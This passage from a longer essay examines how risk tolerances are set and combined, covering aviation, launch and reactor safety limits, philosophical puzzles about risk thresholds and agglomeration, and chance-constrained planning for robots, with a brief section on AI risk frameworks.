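Consent can still justify different limits for different people. The eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* limits the risk from each American rocket launch to one in a million for any member of the public, and to one in 100,000 for people who have to work at or beside the site on other business. A plausible reason is that these workers know about the danger and are paid to be there.

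Asking people can also reveal harms that the experts left out. The reactor committee discussed the loss of farmland and of underground water supplies, but it proposed no limits because it had no sound basis for choosing them. Residents might have cared mainly about these losses. Consultation is therefore more useful for deciding which events count as violations, and who should be protected from them, than for choosing between a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and one of 10⁻⁷.

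### Three industries on one scale

The launch rules also cap the total risk to the public at 10⁻⁴ expected casualties per launch, or one casualty in 10,000 launches on average. IAASS, an association of space-safety specialists, recommends the same figure, partly because it kept the annual risk to people on the ground three times lower than the risk from conventional aviation under the conditions of the time. Comparisons like that go out of date. If the number of launches triples at the same risk per launch, the advantage over aviation disappears, even though every launch still complies.

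The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ can allow a higher annual risk than the core-damage objective of 10⁻⁴, even though the number is 100,000 times smaller. The aviation limit applies to each flight hour and to each type of catastrophic failure, while the core-damage objective applies to a full year of a reactor's operation. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and has an assumed hundred types of catastrophic failure, each at the limit, has an annual risk of 3 × 10⁻⁴, three times the figure for a reactor. The events also differ, since a core can suffer damage without harming anyone outside the plant.

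It is fairer to compare the risks to one person over a year. The table assumes 50 hours of flying, 50 launches from a nearby site and an ordinary accident risk of 5 in 10,000. It also assumes that every activity uses its full allowance, though most will not in practice.

| Person | Allowance | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Airline passenger | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, for all catastrophic system failures | 5 in a million |
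| Neighbour of a launch site | 10⁻⁶ per launch | 50 in a million |
| Neighbour of a reactor | 0.1 per cent of ordinary accident risk | 0.5 in a million |

The allowances differ by a factor of a hundred, only partly because the launch figure includes injuries as well as deaths. The neighbour of the launch site has a higher allowance than the passenger, even though the passenger chose to fly and benefits from the flight. Society has not accepted a single level of risk that a robot's designer could look up.

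### Severity and the tail fraction

A limit on CVaR needs a tail fraction α, a scale of losses and a cap, and each involves the same kind of choice. The tail fraction has a unit too. Suppose the robot has a one in a million chance of a collision on each trip, with a loss of 100. Over single trips, its CVaR at 5 per cent is

0.000001 × 100 / 0.05 = 0.002.

For years of 10,000 trips each, the average yearly loss is 1 and the CVaR at 5 per cent is 20. A CVaR cap of 1 permits the robot if the designer averages over the worst 5 per cent of trips, but forbids it if the designer averages over the worst 5 per cent of years.

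The owner also needs to set the tail fraction and the cap together. When every violation is equally bad, only the product of the two matters, so halving the tail fraction and doubling the cap makes the constraint no stricter.

The loss scale can change which of two options has the lower CVaR. Suppose one route has a 2 per cent chance of breaking somebody's leg and another has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing somebody. If a broken leg counts as 10 and a death as 100, CVaR at 5 per cent is 4 for the first route and 2 for the second. If a death counts as 1,000, the second route's CVaR rises to 20. No statistical method can choose between those scales, so the designer has to decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death, and whether fifty deaths at once are worse than fifty separate deaths.

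The aviation classes don't need a complete scale because they set a separate probability limit for each level of severity. The top level is crude. The FAA defines "multiple fatalities" as two or more, so the same limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to an accident that kills two people and one that kills five hundred.

The launch rules in eCFR also require extra protection against high-consequence events, because a limit of 10⁻⁴ casualties on average would by itself allow a one in ten million chance of killing a thousand people. An operator can provide this protection by being able to abort the flight, by demonstrating enough reliability, or by showing that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause at most 0.001 casualties on average if it happened. That last figure is closely related to CVaR. If a rocket harms people only when it fails, and it fails with probability p, then its CVaR at a tail fraction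 of p is the average number of casualties given a failure. A rocket that fails once in a hundred launches could meet the overall limit with 0.01 casualties per failure, ten times what this test allows. Setting the tail fraction α near the probability of failure therefore makes CVaR reflect how bad a failure would be, even if failures are rare.

### False precision and licences to harm

Regulators don't claim to measure risk as precisely as a figure like 10⁻⁹ may suggest. The FAA accepts a calculated value up to about three times the limit as "on the order of" it, and warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable. Meeting the limit doesn't help if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The reactor committee also expected that engineering judgement would often be the main basis for a decision, and saw numerical goals as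 benchmarks for that judgement. This is a reasonable defence of numerical limits for an expert panel, but a weaker one for an automatic agent, which compares its own estimate with δ and has no panel to overrule it.

Public Citizen's representative at the NRC's workshop raised a more political worry, that revised goals would serve to relax the regulations, and he doubted the risk calculations behind them. The NRC's policy gives some support to that fear. Travers describes the goals as "not limits, but something to strive to attain", yet they also guide the staff on how far to go when proposing safety improvements. A number meant as an aim for operators can therefore limit what the regulator asks of them. ALARA answers part of the objection by requiring cheap improvements even when risk is already within the limit, but only if that duty continues after the goal is met.

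Every figure here is partly arbitrary, and any replacement would be too. Philosophers have tried to do better by deriving a threshold from principles about duty, but Tarsney's 0.5 is of no use to an airline. A partly arbitrary number can still work as a limit if somebody fixes it before knowing which options it will rule out. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour has no deep advantage over 31, but either would constrain a driver unless he chose it after checking the time.

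### Tolerances for AI

Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to specifying criteria for acceptable systemic risk in advance, and to using them to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The experts who led the drafting call the code a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, in a statement on the same site. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers choose the acceptable level themselves but must define measurable tiers of risk beforehand, so that they can't loosen them just before a release.

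These tiers are defined by what a model can do, not by how much risk is tolerable. For example, a tier might begin where a model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The probability of harm also depends on how many people would try, how often the safeguards stop them and what else they would need. Defining tiers by capability is understandable, because capability is easier to test than the probability of a disaster, but two companies with identical tiers could be accepting very different risks.

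Anthropic's constitution for Claude states its threshold in words, not as a number. Its hard constraints apply only in flagrant cases, where Claude knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks this quite likely. Claude handles less certain cases by overall judgement. This resembles Huemer's third view with a high threshold. A 10 per cent chance of assisting a mass killing is hardly "quite likely", so protection against that risk has to come from Claude's judgement.

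Copying a number from aviation would not help much, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes to supply an accepted rate, and nobody can list the failure conditions of a system that people use for almost anything. The unit would also be awkward. If a model gives a billion answers a day, a tolerance of one in a billion per answer allows an average of one violation a day.

The nuclear comparison is easier to apply elsewhere because it starts from the risks people already face. If the violation is an accident that kills everyone, holding each person's risk to 0.1 per cent of an ordinary accident risk of 5 in 10,000 would limit its probability to one in two million per year. Applying the reactor committee's exponent of 1.2 for large accidents to eight billion deaths lowers the limit to roughly one in 190 million per year. Both limits are based only on the people now alive, and anyone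 who also cares about future generations would want a lower limit.

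## Can two permitted risks add up to a forbidden one?

Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different routes. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, and the only way to save either group is to shoot the skier above it. The woman with the rifle believes that she ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save the victims, but that she must never kill someone who endangers them by accident. She can't tell which kind of skier she is looking at. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, use this case against the threshold view. (Michael Smith is not the Smith of the three medicines, who is Martin Smith.)

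Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and each skier independently has a 9 per cent chance of being innocent. Each shot is below the threshold and saves ten lives, so she ought to shoot the first skier and she ought to shoot the second. But if she shoots both, her chance of killing at least one innocent person is

1 − 0.91² = 17.2 per cent,

so she must not shoot both.

No threshold t strictly between 0 and 1 avoids this problem. If two independent risks each have probability p, the probability that at least one occurs is 2p − p². This exceeds t when p equals t, so it also exceeds t when p is just below t, where each risk is permitted alone but the pair is forbidden.

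### The principle that fails

Under the principle of agglomeration, an agent who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both. The version for permissions needs a condition, because doing one permitted act can remove the permission to do another. A patient may take either of two painkillers, for example, but not both. Huemer includes such a condition in the principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If A is permissible whether or not the agent does B, and B is permissible whether or not she does A, then doing both is permissible. The skiers meet the condition, since the second skier is 9 per cent likely to be innocent whatever happens to the first.

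Huemer shows that thresholds cause the opposite problem for someone who thinks that a great work of art is worth more than any amount of poverty relief. A donor has $20,000, and each of two artists needs $10,000 to keep working. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold. Giving to only one artist is a mistake, because the chance is too small to count and the money would do more for the poor, but giving to both is right, because their combined chance is above the threshold.

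A defender of thresholds might answer that "shooting both" describes two acts rather than a single act. Jackson and Smith reply with a variant in which the woman is skilled enough to kill both skiers with one bullet. Firing it is a single act with a 17.2 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. It would be strange if she were permitted to kill them both with two bullets but not with one.

Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that the problem is general. It affects any theory that forbids an act because of its own risk, without comparing it with the alternatives, if the theory permits some risks and forbids others and the moral features of one act don't alter those of another. Under such a theory, enough permitted acts will add up to a forbidden course of action, so the same conduct is permitted under one description and forbidden under another. The proof covers limits on expected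 harm and variance as well as probability. A cap on CVaR has the same problem, since two robots can each meet a cap that they exceed together.

### Protecting people one at a time

According to Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend the threshold by basing the prohibition on killing on each person's claim against being killed. Each skier can object to the 9 per cent chance that he is innocent. But nobody can object to the 17.2 per cent chance that at least one of them is innocent, because the two skiers together are not a further person with a claim of their own. So if the woman may shoot each skier, she may shoot both.

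This reply works well for the single bullet, because each skier has the same 9 per cent chance of being innocent however many bullets the shooter uses, so the verdict doesn't change. It also fits the common view that a country may run criminal courts, which will convict some innocent people over the years, but may not knowingly punish one innocent person.

Tenenbaum uses an imagined virus to test the view that risks count only person by person. A man wants to drive to a shop for running shoes, and officials tell him that driving will release a virus from his car. At any moment exactly one person in the world is vulnerable to it, and it will move from host to host until it finds and kills that person. Somebody will almost certainly die within the hour, but each person's chance of being the victim is about one in seven billion. That is less than the risk the man would impose on his personal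 trainer by giving him an ordinary lift to the shop. The person-by-person view would therefore permit him to drive, though he plainly may not.

The philosopher Tomi Francis makes a related complaint, that judging risks in advance from each person's point of view gives implausible priority to identified victims over statistical ones. He also rejects judging risks only by how many people end up harmed, because this ignores the separateness of persons.

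Tenenbaum also cites Huemer's objection that the reply doesn't cover a series of tiny risks to one person who is known to be innocent. Each risk may be below the threshold while the total is far above it. A defender could fix this by limiting the total risk to each person instead of the risk from each act, but that gives up the threshold for single acts and still lets the man drive.

### Where a threshold of 0.5 comes from

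Tarsney defends thresholds differently, by trying to derive one using stochastic dominance, a test that compares two options without multiplying values by probabilities. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. If a coin is fair, a ticket that pays $2 on tails dominates one that pays $1 on heads, even though the second ticket pays more when the coin lands heads.

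Tarsney's main example is a man with tickets for a big game who may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. He can't reach her to ask. If he made no promise, going to the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. If he did promise, Tarsney assigns +∞ to keeping his word and −∞ to breaking it, as in the infinite-penalty model. When the chance that he promised is 0.5, the options have the following probabilities of reaching each level.

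| Result at least as good as | Painting | Game |
|---|---|---|
| a broken promise (−∞) | 1 | 1 |
| painting without a promise (5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| the game without a promise (20) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a kept promise (+∞) | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is ahead in two rows and never behind, so it dominates and he ought to paint. The third row determines how likely the promise must be for painting to dominate, because painting reaches 20 only if he promised and the game reaches 20 only if he didn't. If the chance that he promised were 0.49, the game would be ahead in that row by 0.51 to 0.49, and dominance would no longer require him to paint.

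The threshold falls when the outcome of the game is uncertain. If his team has a one in three chance of losing, and a loss makes the game worth −10, then the chance that the game is worth 20 is two thirds of the chance that he made no promise. Painting then dominates if the probability that he made the promise is at least 0.4.

The derivation addresses the objection that any threshold is arbitrary. It also avoids the paralysis that infinite penalties cause, because the test uses only the order of the outcomes, so scores of 9,001 and −9,001 would give the same result as the infinities.

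But the result depends on giving a kept promise the highest possible score, and most prohibitions don't work like that. A man who kills nobody this afternoon hasn't achieved something better than every possible pleasure. If the safe option is worth 5 whatever the facts are, it has no chance of reaching 20, so it can't dominate a risky option that has even a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Dominance would then permit a 99 per cent risk of killing somebody. In other work, Tarsney answers this by adding "background uncertainty" about how much value the world contains apart from the choice. Under that assumption, dominance requires only one of the two extreme scores, and the threshold can fall as close to zero as one likes. It also falls as the violation becomes more serious, and rises with how much the agent must give up to avoid it. These are sensible features, but the threshold then depends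 on how uncertain the agent is about matters unrelated to her act.

### One choice at a time

Tarsney responds to the skiers case with a view he calls Minimalism, which holds that only single choices can be assessed for risk. Shooting the first skier and shooting the second are separate choices, and the pair has no risk assessment of its own. So if she ought to take each shot, she ought to take both, and agglomeration holds.

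He argues for this from how prohibitions normally work. A person who holds that lying is wrong shouldn't lie now even to avoid later telling five equally bad lies. The prohibition applies to the choice in front of her, and she can't trade it against later ones. That is true, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion, because someone can refuse to tell one lie to prevent five and also refuse to start on a course of action that will almost certainly involve a lie.

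Tarsney compares the single-bullet case to a set of four buttons. One sends a friend a white lie about his haircut, another steals $1,000 from a large corporation for charity, a third does both, and the last does neither. The agent presses only one button, but she decides both whether to lie and whether to steal. Similarly, a woman who could shoot either skier separately makes two choices even if she carries them out with one bullet. Tarsney suggests counting choices by the number of things the agent can control independently.

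This leads to an odd result if she can only kill both skiers with one bullet or spare both. She now controls only one thing, so she makes one choice, and the threshold forbids it because the risk is 17.2 per cent. She may fire the one bullet only if she also had the option of firing two. Tarsney calls this "extremely counterintuitive" but accepts it as a consequence of his view. The reply that protects people one at a time avoids this result.

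### Priorities, caps and filters

Lee-Stronach's proof applies to theories that judge an act by its own risk alone, so he looks for a solution in theories that compare options. One is the duty-first ranking that kept the delivery robot in its depot. It applies the same rule to a single act and a series, so it avoids the agglomeration problem, but it is extremely cautious. *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2020) makes such priorities workable by ignoring very small risks. The skier problem can then recur with smaller risks, because two risks that are each small enough to ignore may together be too large to ignore.

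His other solution caps the value of doing good when it competes with a duty, as in the earlier example where killing an innocent person costs 1,000 and saving lives is never worth more than 100. Suppose saving ten people is worth 95 and saving twenty is worth 99. One shot has an expected value of 95 − 0.09 × 1,000 = 5, and both shots have an expected value of 99 − 180 = −81. The woman ought to shoot one skier and leave the other. This doesn't breach Huemer's principle, because the second shot is permissible only if she hasn't fired the first. Lee-Stronach and Seth Lazar explore the approach in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, which argues that absolutists can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory.

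The ten people below the second skier can reasonably ask why their lives are worth only 4 once ten strangers are safe. Lee-Stronach answers that the value of doing good depends on not doing wrong in the process, so torturing a child cancels much or all of the good it brings about. He finds the same idea in Kant, who held that a good will is the condition of every other good. Lee-Stronach's answer explains well why no number of happy people would justify the torture, but it explains the cap less well here, since the second group's lives lose their value even if both skiers are guilty and the woman has wronged nobody.

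Barrington's filter on expected duty value has the same problem if it is applied to each act separately. Suppose killing an innocent person has a duty value of −1 and the cut-off is −0.1. If each shot has a 9% chance of killing an innocent person, it scores −0.09 and passes, but the two shots together score −0.18 and fail. The filter therefore needs a rule about which acts to add together.

### Risk as a kind of act

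Tenenbaum thinks the argument goes wrong earlier, when it multiplies a wrong by its probability. Multiplying makes sense for someone who wants to bring about as much of some value as possible. But a person who thinks lying is disrespectful isn't trying to minimise the total disrespect in the world, so it is unclear what it would mean for a 50% chance of lying to be half as wrong as a lie.

On Tenenbaum's view, moral rules apply to kinds of intentional act, and risk changes which kind of act somebody performs. Killing, seriously endangering a person, and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds. They shade into one another as the probability of harm rises, but probability alone doesn't determine which kind an act is. Tenenbaum describes himself as a poor driver and a hopeless shot, so a passenger might be more likely to die on a drive with him than if he fired a few bullets at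 that person from ten metres. He would still be endangering the person by shooting but not by giving them a lift.

Which acts are permissible depends partly on what the agent knows. If she may kill only when she knows that the target is a deliberate attacker, then at a 9 per cent risk she presumably doesn't know this about either skier and may shoot neither. The conflict disappears because no probabilities are added together. Tarsney mentions a similar proposal by Yoaav Isaacs, in which an agent may take a moral risk only if she knows that the act isn't of the forbidden kind.

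This answer depends heavily on what the agent knows. Tenenbaum imagines a man who charges children $20 to stroke his llama, which he knows doesn't spit. He then learns that one little girl would be in agony for life if a llama spat on her, and now he shouldn't let her near it. Multiplying the probability of harm by its severity explains this easily, because the same small probability applies to a much greater harm. Tenenbaum says instead that when so much is at stake, the owner may no longer know that the llama won't spit. That may be right, but then what counts as knowledge varies with the severity of the harm, much as a probability threshold would.

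The adding-up problem also arises for a soldier who knows of each person he shoots that he is an attacker, but also knows that in a long enough war he will make a mistake. Tenenbaum accepts that a series can be wrong even though each act in it would be permissible by itself, and counts this as a strength of his view. He compares pulling the trigger once at somebody with a revolver that has four of its six chambers loaded to doing so once with each of six revolvers that have one chamber loaded. The chance of at least one live shot is 66.7 per cent in the first case and 66.5 per cent in the second, and it would be absurd to allow only the second. Together, the six shots are the same kind of act as the single shot. Setting up a criminal court, by contrast, is a different kind of act from convicting one defendant, so the near-certainty of some wrongful convictions doesn't make it wrong to set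 up the court.

An everyday example shows how separate risks come to be judged as a bundle. A man takes his dog to work, where one unknown colleague has a dangerous allergy that would matter only if she were trapped with the dog in a broken lift. The risk is tiny, and he is permitted to take it. Then he becomes the lift operator and rides the lift with his dog all day. Each ride is as safe as before, but his new job makes it natural to judge the rides together, and together they are dangerous. This is a convincing description of how people think, but it is less helpful for deciding beforehand where a bundle begins and ends.

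### Abnormal instead of improbable

Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, proposes rethinking risk instead of rights. On the account he favours, an outcome's risk depends on how abnormal it would be, not on how probable it is. One way to understand abnormality is by how much explanation an event would need. If a structurally sound bridge collapsed on a calm day, the collapse would need a special explanation. The drawing of a particular lottery number would not, even though it is very improbable, because some number has to come up.

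Suppose two reliable witnesses have each identified one of the skiers as an attacker, and such witnesses are wrong 9 per cent of the time. If a skier is innocent, something must have gone wrong with that skier's witness. An outcome that can happen in two ways is only as abnormal as the more normal of the two, so "at least one witness was wrong" is as abnormal as "this witness was wrong". By this measure, shooting both skiers is no riskier than shooting one, and agglomeration holds without exceptions.

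The account also distinguishes cases that a probability threshold treats alike. If the woman knows only that 91 of every 100 skiers on that slope are attackers, a skier's innocence would need no explanation. She is therefore not allowed to shoot, even though the probability that the skier is innocent is still 9 per cent. Many people similarly think courts should not convict a defendant on statistics about a group.

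The feature that saves agglomeration causes trouble with large numbers. Suppose there are a thousand skiers, each with such a witness against him. Judged by normalcy, shooting all of them would be no riskier than shooting one, although about 90 of the dead would be innocent. Normalcy would also overstate the risk from a component that fails at random once in a billion hours, if a random failure needs no more explanation than a lottery result. Normalcy may be a good guide to what one person owes another given the evidence about him, but it can't replace probability where the number of deaths matters.

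### A thousand buttons

Tarsney ends by challenging the view that some risk of a violation is permissible but a certain violation is not. Each step of the argument permits something very similar to what the previous step permitted.

1. One agent may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten people for certain.
2. A thousand agents may each do so, at different times and places and with different people at stake.
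3. One agent may run all thousand risks during her life, deciding on each separately.
4. She may run them all at once. Tarsney makes her an alien with a thousand fingers and a button for each target.
5. She may carry out the thousand decisions with one movement, by pressing a master button.
6. She may press the master button even if there are no separate buttons, so that she makes only one choice.
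7. She may press it even if exactly ten of the thousand targets are certain to be innocent, though she doesn't know which.
8. She may press it even if she knows their names.

By the second step, the probability of at least one innocent death is already 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99996. By the last, she is permitted to knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000. If every step is true, an absolute prohibition on killing the innocent is false.

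Rejecting the first step means tolerating no risk, which would rule out almost every action. Tarsney stops at the sixth step, as Minimalism requires. The agent may press a master button that stands in for a thousand choices, but not a button that offers a single choice. He claims only that stopping at any other step is worse, not that this result is attractive.

He doesn't say where his opponents would stop, but their views suggest it. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch could accept the first seven steps, because each target is still only 1 per cent likely to be innocent. They would have to stop at the eighth, when ten people become certain to be innocent. Tarsney objects that the agent could then kill ten innocent people as long as she avoided learning who they were. A chance constraint rewards ignorance in the same way when it is applied again after each piece of news. Tenenbaum would probably stop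 at the third or fourth step, since a thousand button presses by one agent resemble his example of the six revolvers. Martin Smith's account could reject the first step if the 1 per cent came from statistics alone. Huemer, who gives killing a finite weight, can accept every step and the conclusion. Jackson and Smith also conclude that uncertainty defeats absolutism.

### Act, life, victim or group

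Each stopping place reflects a different view of what the limit applies to. For each view, the table gives the probability to compare with the threshold.

| The limit belongs to | A thousand agents, one button each | One agent, a thousand separate buttons | One agent, master button only |
|---|---|---|---|
| an act | 1% | 1% | 99.996% |
| an agent's life | 1% | 99.996% | 99.996% |
| a victim | 1% | 1% | 1% |
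| a group of agents | 99.996% | 99.996% | 99.996% |

A limit on the risk to each victim protects people from being singled out, but the virus case shows that it can't be the only limit. A limit on the risk from each act fails in the case of the six revolvers. Tarsney objects that, under a lifetime limit, one rescuer could save ten people while another had to let them die, only because she had used up her "moral risk budget" on earlier rescues. This objection is serious when lives depend on the next act, but much weaker when the act would only deliver a parcel on time. A group limit goes further and makes one person's permission depend on what strangers have done.

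Whether we assess risk for each act or over a whole life matters less for people who make rules. Each judge in a thousand trials may take only a 1 per cent risk of convicting an innocent person, but a legislator who sets one standard of proof for all the trials makes a single choice that is almost certain to convict at least one. Even on Tarsney's view, that total risk is the one to assess. The same is true of an engineer who gives a delivery robot one policy for all its trips.

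## How does a tolerance add up over a long run of decisions?

An engineer who gives a robot one policy for all its trips has to work out how the risks of single steps combine. For independent steps, the formula is the one already used for a year of trips. If each of T steps has a probability ε of a violation, the robot gets through them all safely with probability (1 − ε)^T, so its chance of at least one violation is

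1 − (1 − ε)^T.

If each step independently carries a one in 10,000 risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation over 10,000 steps is 63 per cent. The average is one violation per run, but 37 per cent of runs have none and about a quarter have two or more.

Suppose the agent's risk of committing a forbidden act may not exceed ε at any step, whatever has happened so far. Then its chance of avoiding a forbidden act at each step, given that it has avoided one at every earlier step, is at least 1 − ε. Multiplying these chances shows that the risk of at least one forbidden act over T steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T, even if the steps aren't independent.

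When a designer knows only how risky each step looks from the start, the union bound still works:

P(any violation) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T.

The sum of the per-step violation probabilities is an upper bound on the probability that a run contains any violation, because it counts a run once for every violation in it. Splitting a 1 per cent limit equally over 10,000 steps allows each step a one-in-a-million chance of violation. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation is then 0.995 per cent, only slightly below the bound.

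### No constant limit lasts forever

The chance of making T decisions without a violation, (1 − ε)^T, falls towards zero as T grows, however small ε is. A robot that makes one steering decision a second, each with a one in a million chance of a collision, is more likely than not to have hit somebody after 193 hours. The delivery robot drives 5,000 hours a year, so it reaches that point in two weeks. An agent can avoid this if its actual risk keeps falling, but a constant limit doesn't require that.

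To cap the total over an endless run, the per-step limits have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the schedule

ε_t = 6δ/(π²t²)

adds up to exactly δ. If δ is 1 per cent and each step is a trip, the first trip may carry a risk of 0.61 per cent, and the first ten trips together get 94 per cent of the budget. The high street, at one in a million, complies up to trip 77. The back lanes, at one in ten million, comply up to trip 246. From trip 2,466, three months into the robot's service, even staying in the depot at one in a billion exceeds the limit.

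By then the robot has run a total risk of about 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of its budget, because the schedule gave the early trips far more tolerance than they could use and the unused part lapsed. If unused tolerance carried over, 1 per cent would cover 10,000 trips along the high street or 100,000 through the lanes. Even in the depot, it would run out after ten million trips, so a lifetime budget can last forever only if the safest available option keeps getting safer.

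### Spending the budget where it buys most

Risk allocation means dividing a total tolerance among steps. *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a set of course notes by Ayton and Levine (2016), illustrates it with a racing driver who accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of crashing. If she splits the tolerance equally, she has to keep the same safety margin all round the track. She does better to use most of it at the corner, where cutting in close saves time, and very little on the straight, where she is in the middle of the road anyway. The union bound holds for any split, so her total risk is still at most 0.1 per cent.

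*Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) gave a quick method for finding such a split. For a route with five places where the robot might hit something and a total tolerance of 1 per cent, the method first allows 0.2 per cent at each place, converts these limits into safety margins and plans the best path. At four of the places the street is wide, and the path uses only 0.01 per cent at each. At the fifth, a tight corner, it uses the full 0.2 per cent. The method then moves some of the unused tolerance, say half, to the corner. This leaves each wide place with 0.105 per cent and raises the corner to 0.58 per cent. The method plans again with the new margins and repeats the process.

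If the risk at the wide places doesn't change, the corner gets a tolerance of 0.96 per cent. With a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1 metres, the margin there shrinks only from 29 to 23 centimetres, although the risk is nearly five times as high. The change is small because a normal distribution's tail is so thin that the margin depends only weakly on the tolerance. At the best split, any two steps that use all of their tolerance have the same hidden penalty λ, because moving a little tolerance from one to the other gains nothing.

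For linear systems with normally distributed errors, Ono and Williams proved that the search for the best split is convex if the objective function is convex and the total tolerance is at most 50 per cent. Their method never makes the plan worse between rounds, but it may not reach the best split. They tested it on 237 random problems with ten time steps and a total tolerance of 5 per cent. An older method with a much cruder bound on the total risk failed less than once in 100,000 runs but needed almost four times as much control effort as theirs.

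*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2020) extended the idea to a spacecraft that must stay within a cone-shaped approach region while docking. The planner chooses how strongly to correct errors as well as where to fly, and dividing the risk better lets it tolerate more spread in the final position. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) brings risk allocation into controllers that re-plan as they run.

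### When steps share their errors

The plans from Ono and Williams's method failed in 3.78 per cent of simulated runs on average, below the 5 per cent allowed. Part of the gap comes from the union bound, which counts a run once for each step at which it violates a constraint. The bound overstated the risk by at most about a third in these tests, but it can overstate it by much more in other cases.

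The robot may drive beside a wall with a position error that stays constant throughout a run. If the planner checks 100 points along the path and finds a 1 per cent chance of contact at each, the same 1 per cent of runs touch the wall at all 100 points, so the true risk is 1 per cent. Adding the risks gives 100 per cent, and treating them as independent gives 63 per cent. Checking 200 points would double the sum without changing the robot's path.

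In *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) found that planners that add or multiply the risks at separate points can be wrong about the total risk "by many multiples", even in simple examples. A planner that overstates the risk may reject a safe route or find no route at all. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) presents a planner that adds the risks and then reallocates them, and reports that the planner still tends to find no plan in some environments.

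Adding the risks can also underestimate the total. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) points out that a robot can collide with something between two of the points that the planner checks. The sum can therefore be too low when the points are widely spaced, even though it is too high when they are close together.

Janson and colleagues instead simulate whole runs, including the controller's corrections, and count how many end in a collision. They enlarge the obstacles on the planner's map if the share is above the target, or shrink them if it is below, and then plan again. Simulating whole runs accounts for how an error at one step carries over to the next. Because collisions are rare, they simulate errors that make collisions common and then weight each run to correct for this. The estimated collision probability still depends on the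 model of the errors.

### A limit on the whole mission

Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, use a joint chance constraint over time to limit the probability that the system leaves its safe set at any point in the mission. They argue that enforcing this constraint through equal per-step limits becomes too strict on long missions, because the union bound ignores the dependence between violations at successive steps.

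A mission-wide limit doesn't keep the risk constant during the mission. Let the robot's target be a 99 per cent chance of finishing a trip safely, and let the first half of the trip be free of risk. On nine trips out of ten the weather stays dry, and the second half has a 0.5 per cent chance of a collision. On the tenth it rains, and the chance is 5.5 per cent. The total risk is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1 per cent,

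so the plan complies. But once it rains, the robot has only a 94.5 per cent chance of finishing safely.

Wang and Gros prove that if a plan meets the target at the start, the probability of staying safe for the rest of the mission never falls below the target on average, counting missions that have already failed as zero. Over many missions, the share of successes will therefore approach at least the target, but on any particular mission bad luck can leave the robot's probability of staying safe well below the target.

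Their controller makes a new plan at every step. It first calculates how safe the old plan would be from the current state, and then accepts a new plan only if it is at least, say, 99 per cent as safe. The old plan always passes this test, so the controller never runs out of permitted options. If the first plan is 98 per cent safe and the controller re-plans ten times, the whole mission is at least

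0.98 × 0.99¹⁰ = 88.6 per cent

safe. In effect, each new plan may spend 1 per cent of the safety that remains.

Under this rule, a robot caught in the rain may carry on at a risk of 5.5 per cent, but in return it must keep its risk below 1 per cent on dry trips. If it raised its risk to 1 per cent on every dry trip and still accepted 5.5 per cent in the rain, its overall risk would be 1.45 per cent.

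Wang and Gros simulated 100,000 missions of eleven steps each with the figures above, and 99.88 per cent succeeded. The controller failed only about a hundredth as often as the limit allowed, which they attribute to its cautious sampling method for choosing plans. The result is consistent with their theorem but hardly tests it, because the failure rate was so far below the limit.

### States with no way back

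The robot in the rain might still be able to slow down and get back to a 1 per cent risk, but in some states no action can do that. A controller that plans only a short way ahead is particularly likely to end up in such a state, because it detects the danger too late.

Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, simulated a car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. It succeeded in 80 per cent of trials when it planned 0.1 seconds ahead and in 98 per cent when it planned 0.4 seconds ahead. They then calculated in advance the states from which the car could still avoid every obstacle, and required each short plan to end in one of them. Success rose to between 99 and 100 per cent, however far ahead the car planned. For a robot arm carrying coffee, the same requirement raised the number of successes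 from 3 to 11 out of 15. The arm has too many possible states for an exact calculation, so they used a learned approximation, and the formal guarantee no longer applied. The proof also assumes that nothing disturbs the system, so it does not cover the bad luck in the rain example.

Another approach tests how often the controller runs out of permitted actions. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2023), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Nonlinear Safety-Critical Optimal Control*, sample random situations and check whether a controller that has a permitted action now will also have one at the next step. If it passes in all of about 3,000 samples, one can be 95 per cent confident that its probability of passing in another such sample is at least 99.9 per cent. They note that this doesn't guarantee a permitted action at every step of a whole run. If each step independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of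 leaving the controller without one, it would get through 1,000 steps only 37 per cent of the time.

### Stop, hand over or reset

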